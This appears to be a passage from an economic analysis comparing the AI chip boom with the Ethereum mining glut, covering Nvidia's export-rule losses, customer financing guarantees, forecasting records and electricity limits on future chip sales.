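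An export rule can quickly turn such commitments into losses. When the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for parts it had promised to buy, more than three times its 2022 charge. Nvidia now leaves Chinese sales of data-centre chips out of its forecasts, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Forecasters can do the same with any income that a single rule could end.

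### Who pays for the chips

Nvidia knows its AI customers much better than it knew the miners, because there are fewer of them. Four direct customers accounted for 65 per cent of Nvidia's unpaid customer bills in October 2025, according to Game Industry Library. Some direct customers may be server makers that sell to cloud companies, so they aren't necessarily the final users.

The bigger uncertainty is where buyers' money comes from. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and other businesses rose 25 per cent between its April and July quarters, about twice as fast as its sales to the largest cloud companies. Nvidia says many AI clouds and model makers are "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support", and it has begun helping them to pay. It has guaranteed up to $105 billion connected with a data-centre site in Ohio that will lease space to OpenAI for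 20 years, and another $3.5 billion for other cloud companies. Fortune (2026) also reported that Nvidia had publicised investments of nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs.

Nvidia is taking a risk with OpenAI that it did not take with miners. When ether crashed, Nvidia lost sales, but miners did not owe it rent. If OpenAI stopped paying for the Ohio site, Nvidia might have to cover the payments while also losing OpenAI's orders. The guarantees take effect in stages, the first probably in the year to January 2029, and shrink as OpenAI pays. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* concludes that the strategy secures supply and customers but exposes Nvidia to more financing risk.

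Payment terms are also worth watching. Nvidia waited an average of 60 days for payment in the July quarter, up from 45 the quarter before. It attributed this to longer terms for certain large customers with good credit ratings, so the rise isn't evidence of distress, though a similar rise among weaker customers would be.

### Could AI demand fall as sharply?

People who think the AI boom could not end in a similar glut have a strong argument because AI chips earn money differently from mining cards. Ethereum paid out a fixed number of coins, so each new card took income from the others. AI companies sell a service, and more chips let them serve more customers. In August Kress said the leading labs' growth was "limited by compute", not by demand. Her company, Nvidia, sells the chips, but others have also found demand stronger than expected.

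Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The companies had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

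Investors who treated AI as another mining bubble would have made the same mistake. In November 2025 Nvidia's shares fell after it forecast $65 billion of revenue for the next quarter, far more than most analysts expected. Futuriom's *NVIDIA Slams AI Bubble Talk, Market Talks Back* (2025) suggested that there might be a hidden problem in the market. A year later Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue of $130 billion, though for a quarter with an extra week.

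Todd's results are a good reason not to predict a bust just because growth has been fast, but they are weaker evidence that growth will continue. Forecasts that extend recent growth are too low while growth speeds up and too high after it stops. Nvidia's revenue was 7 per cent above its own forecast in the latest quarter, but 17 per cent below it in one quarter of 2022.

Those who expect a reversal can point out that AI income still has to catch up with spending. In the July quarter Nvidia was selling data-centre products at a rate of $356 billion a year, more than three times Todd's figure for the two labs. The comparison is rough, because chips last several years and large companies such as Google and Meta also use them for their own products. But the purchases depend on investors believing that AI income will keep growing quickly. Ether's price also depended on belief, which can change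 faster than factories can adjust production.

Chip purchases can also fall while people use AI more than ever. Suppose companies own 100 chips and want 200 next year, so they buy 100. If they want 250 the year after, they buy only 50. They are using 25 per cent more chips, but the chip maker's sales have halved. Something similar happened with Ethereum, whose hash rate just before the Merge was still less than a fifth below its record, months after card sales had slumped.

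Electricity may force such a slowdown. The IEA projects that under governments' stated policies, the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. It expects AI facilities to account for three quarters of the increase, so they would need an average of about 44 gigawatts of extra power. Nvidia expects one generation of its equipment at the roughly 4.25-gigawatt Ohio site to bring in $150–200 billion. At that ratio, 44 gigawatts could power $1.5–2.1 trillion of equipment. Nvidia's forecasts imply sales of about $1.1 trillion in the two years to January 2028. At the same pace, its sales would reach most or all of the $1.5–2.1 trillion about a year later.

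This limit is rough. Some new chips will replace old ones and need no extra power, which raises the limit, while Google's TPUs and other rival chips use some of the power, which lowers it. The IEA's projection may also be too low, as many AI forecasts have been. But if it is about right, Nvidia's sales growth will have to slow before 2030, even if AI remains as popular as it is now.

AI use is therefore unlikely to stop as abruptly as Ethereum mining did, since no planned event would make the chips useless overnight. A sharp fall in chip purchases is much more plausible, and could happen within a few months if lenders lost confidence. Chip makers' revenue would fall as it did in 2022, but the computing capacity already installed would remain, so forecasts of AI computing need to treat chip sales and installed capacity separately.
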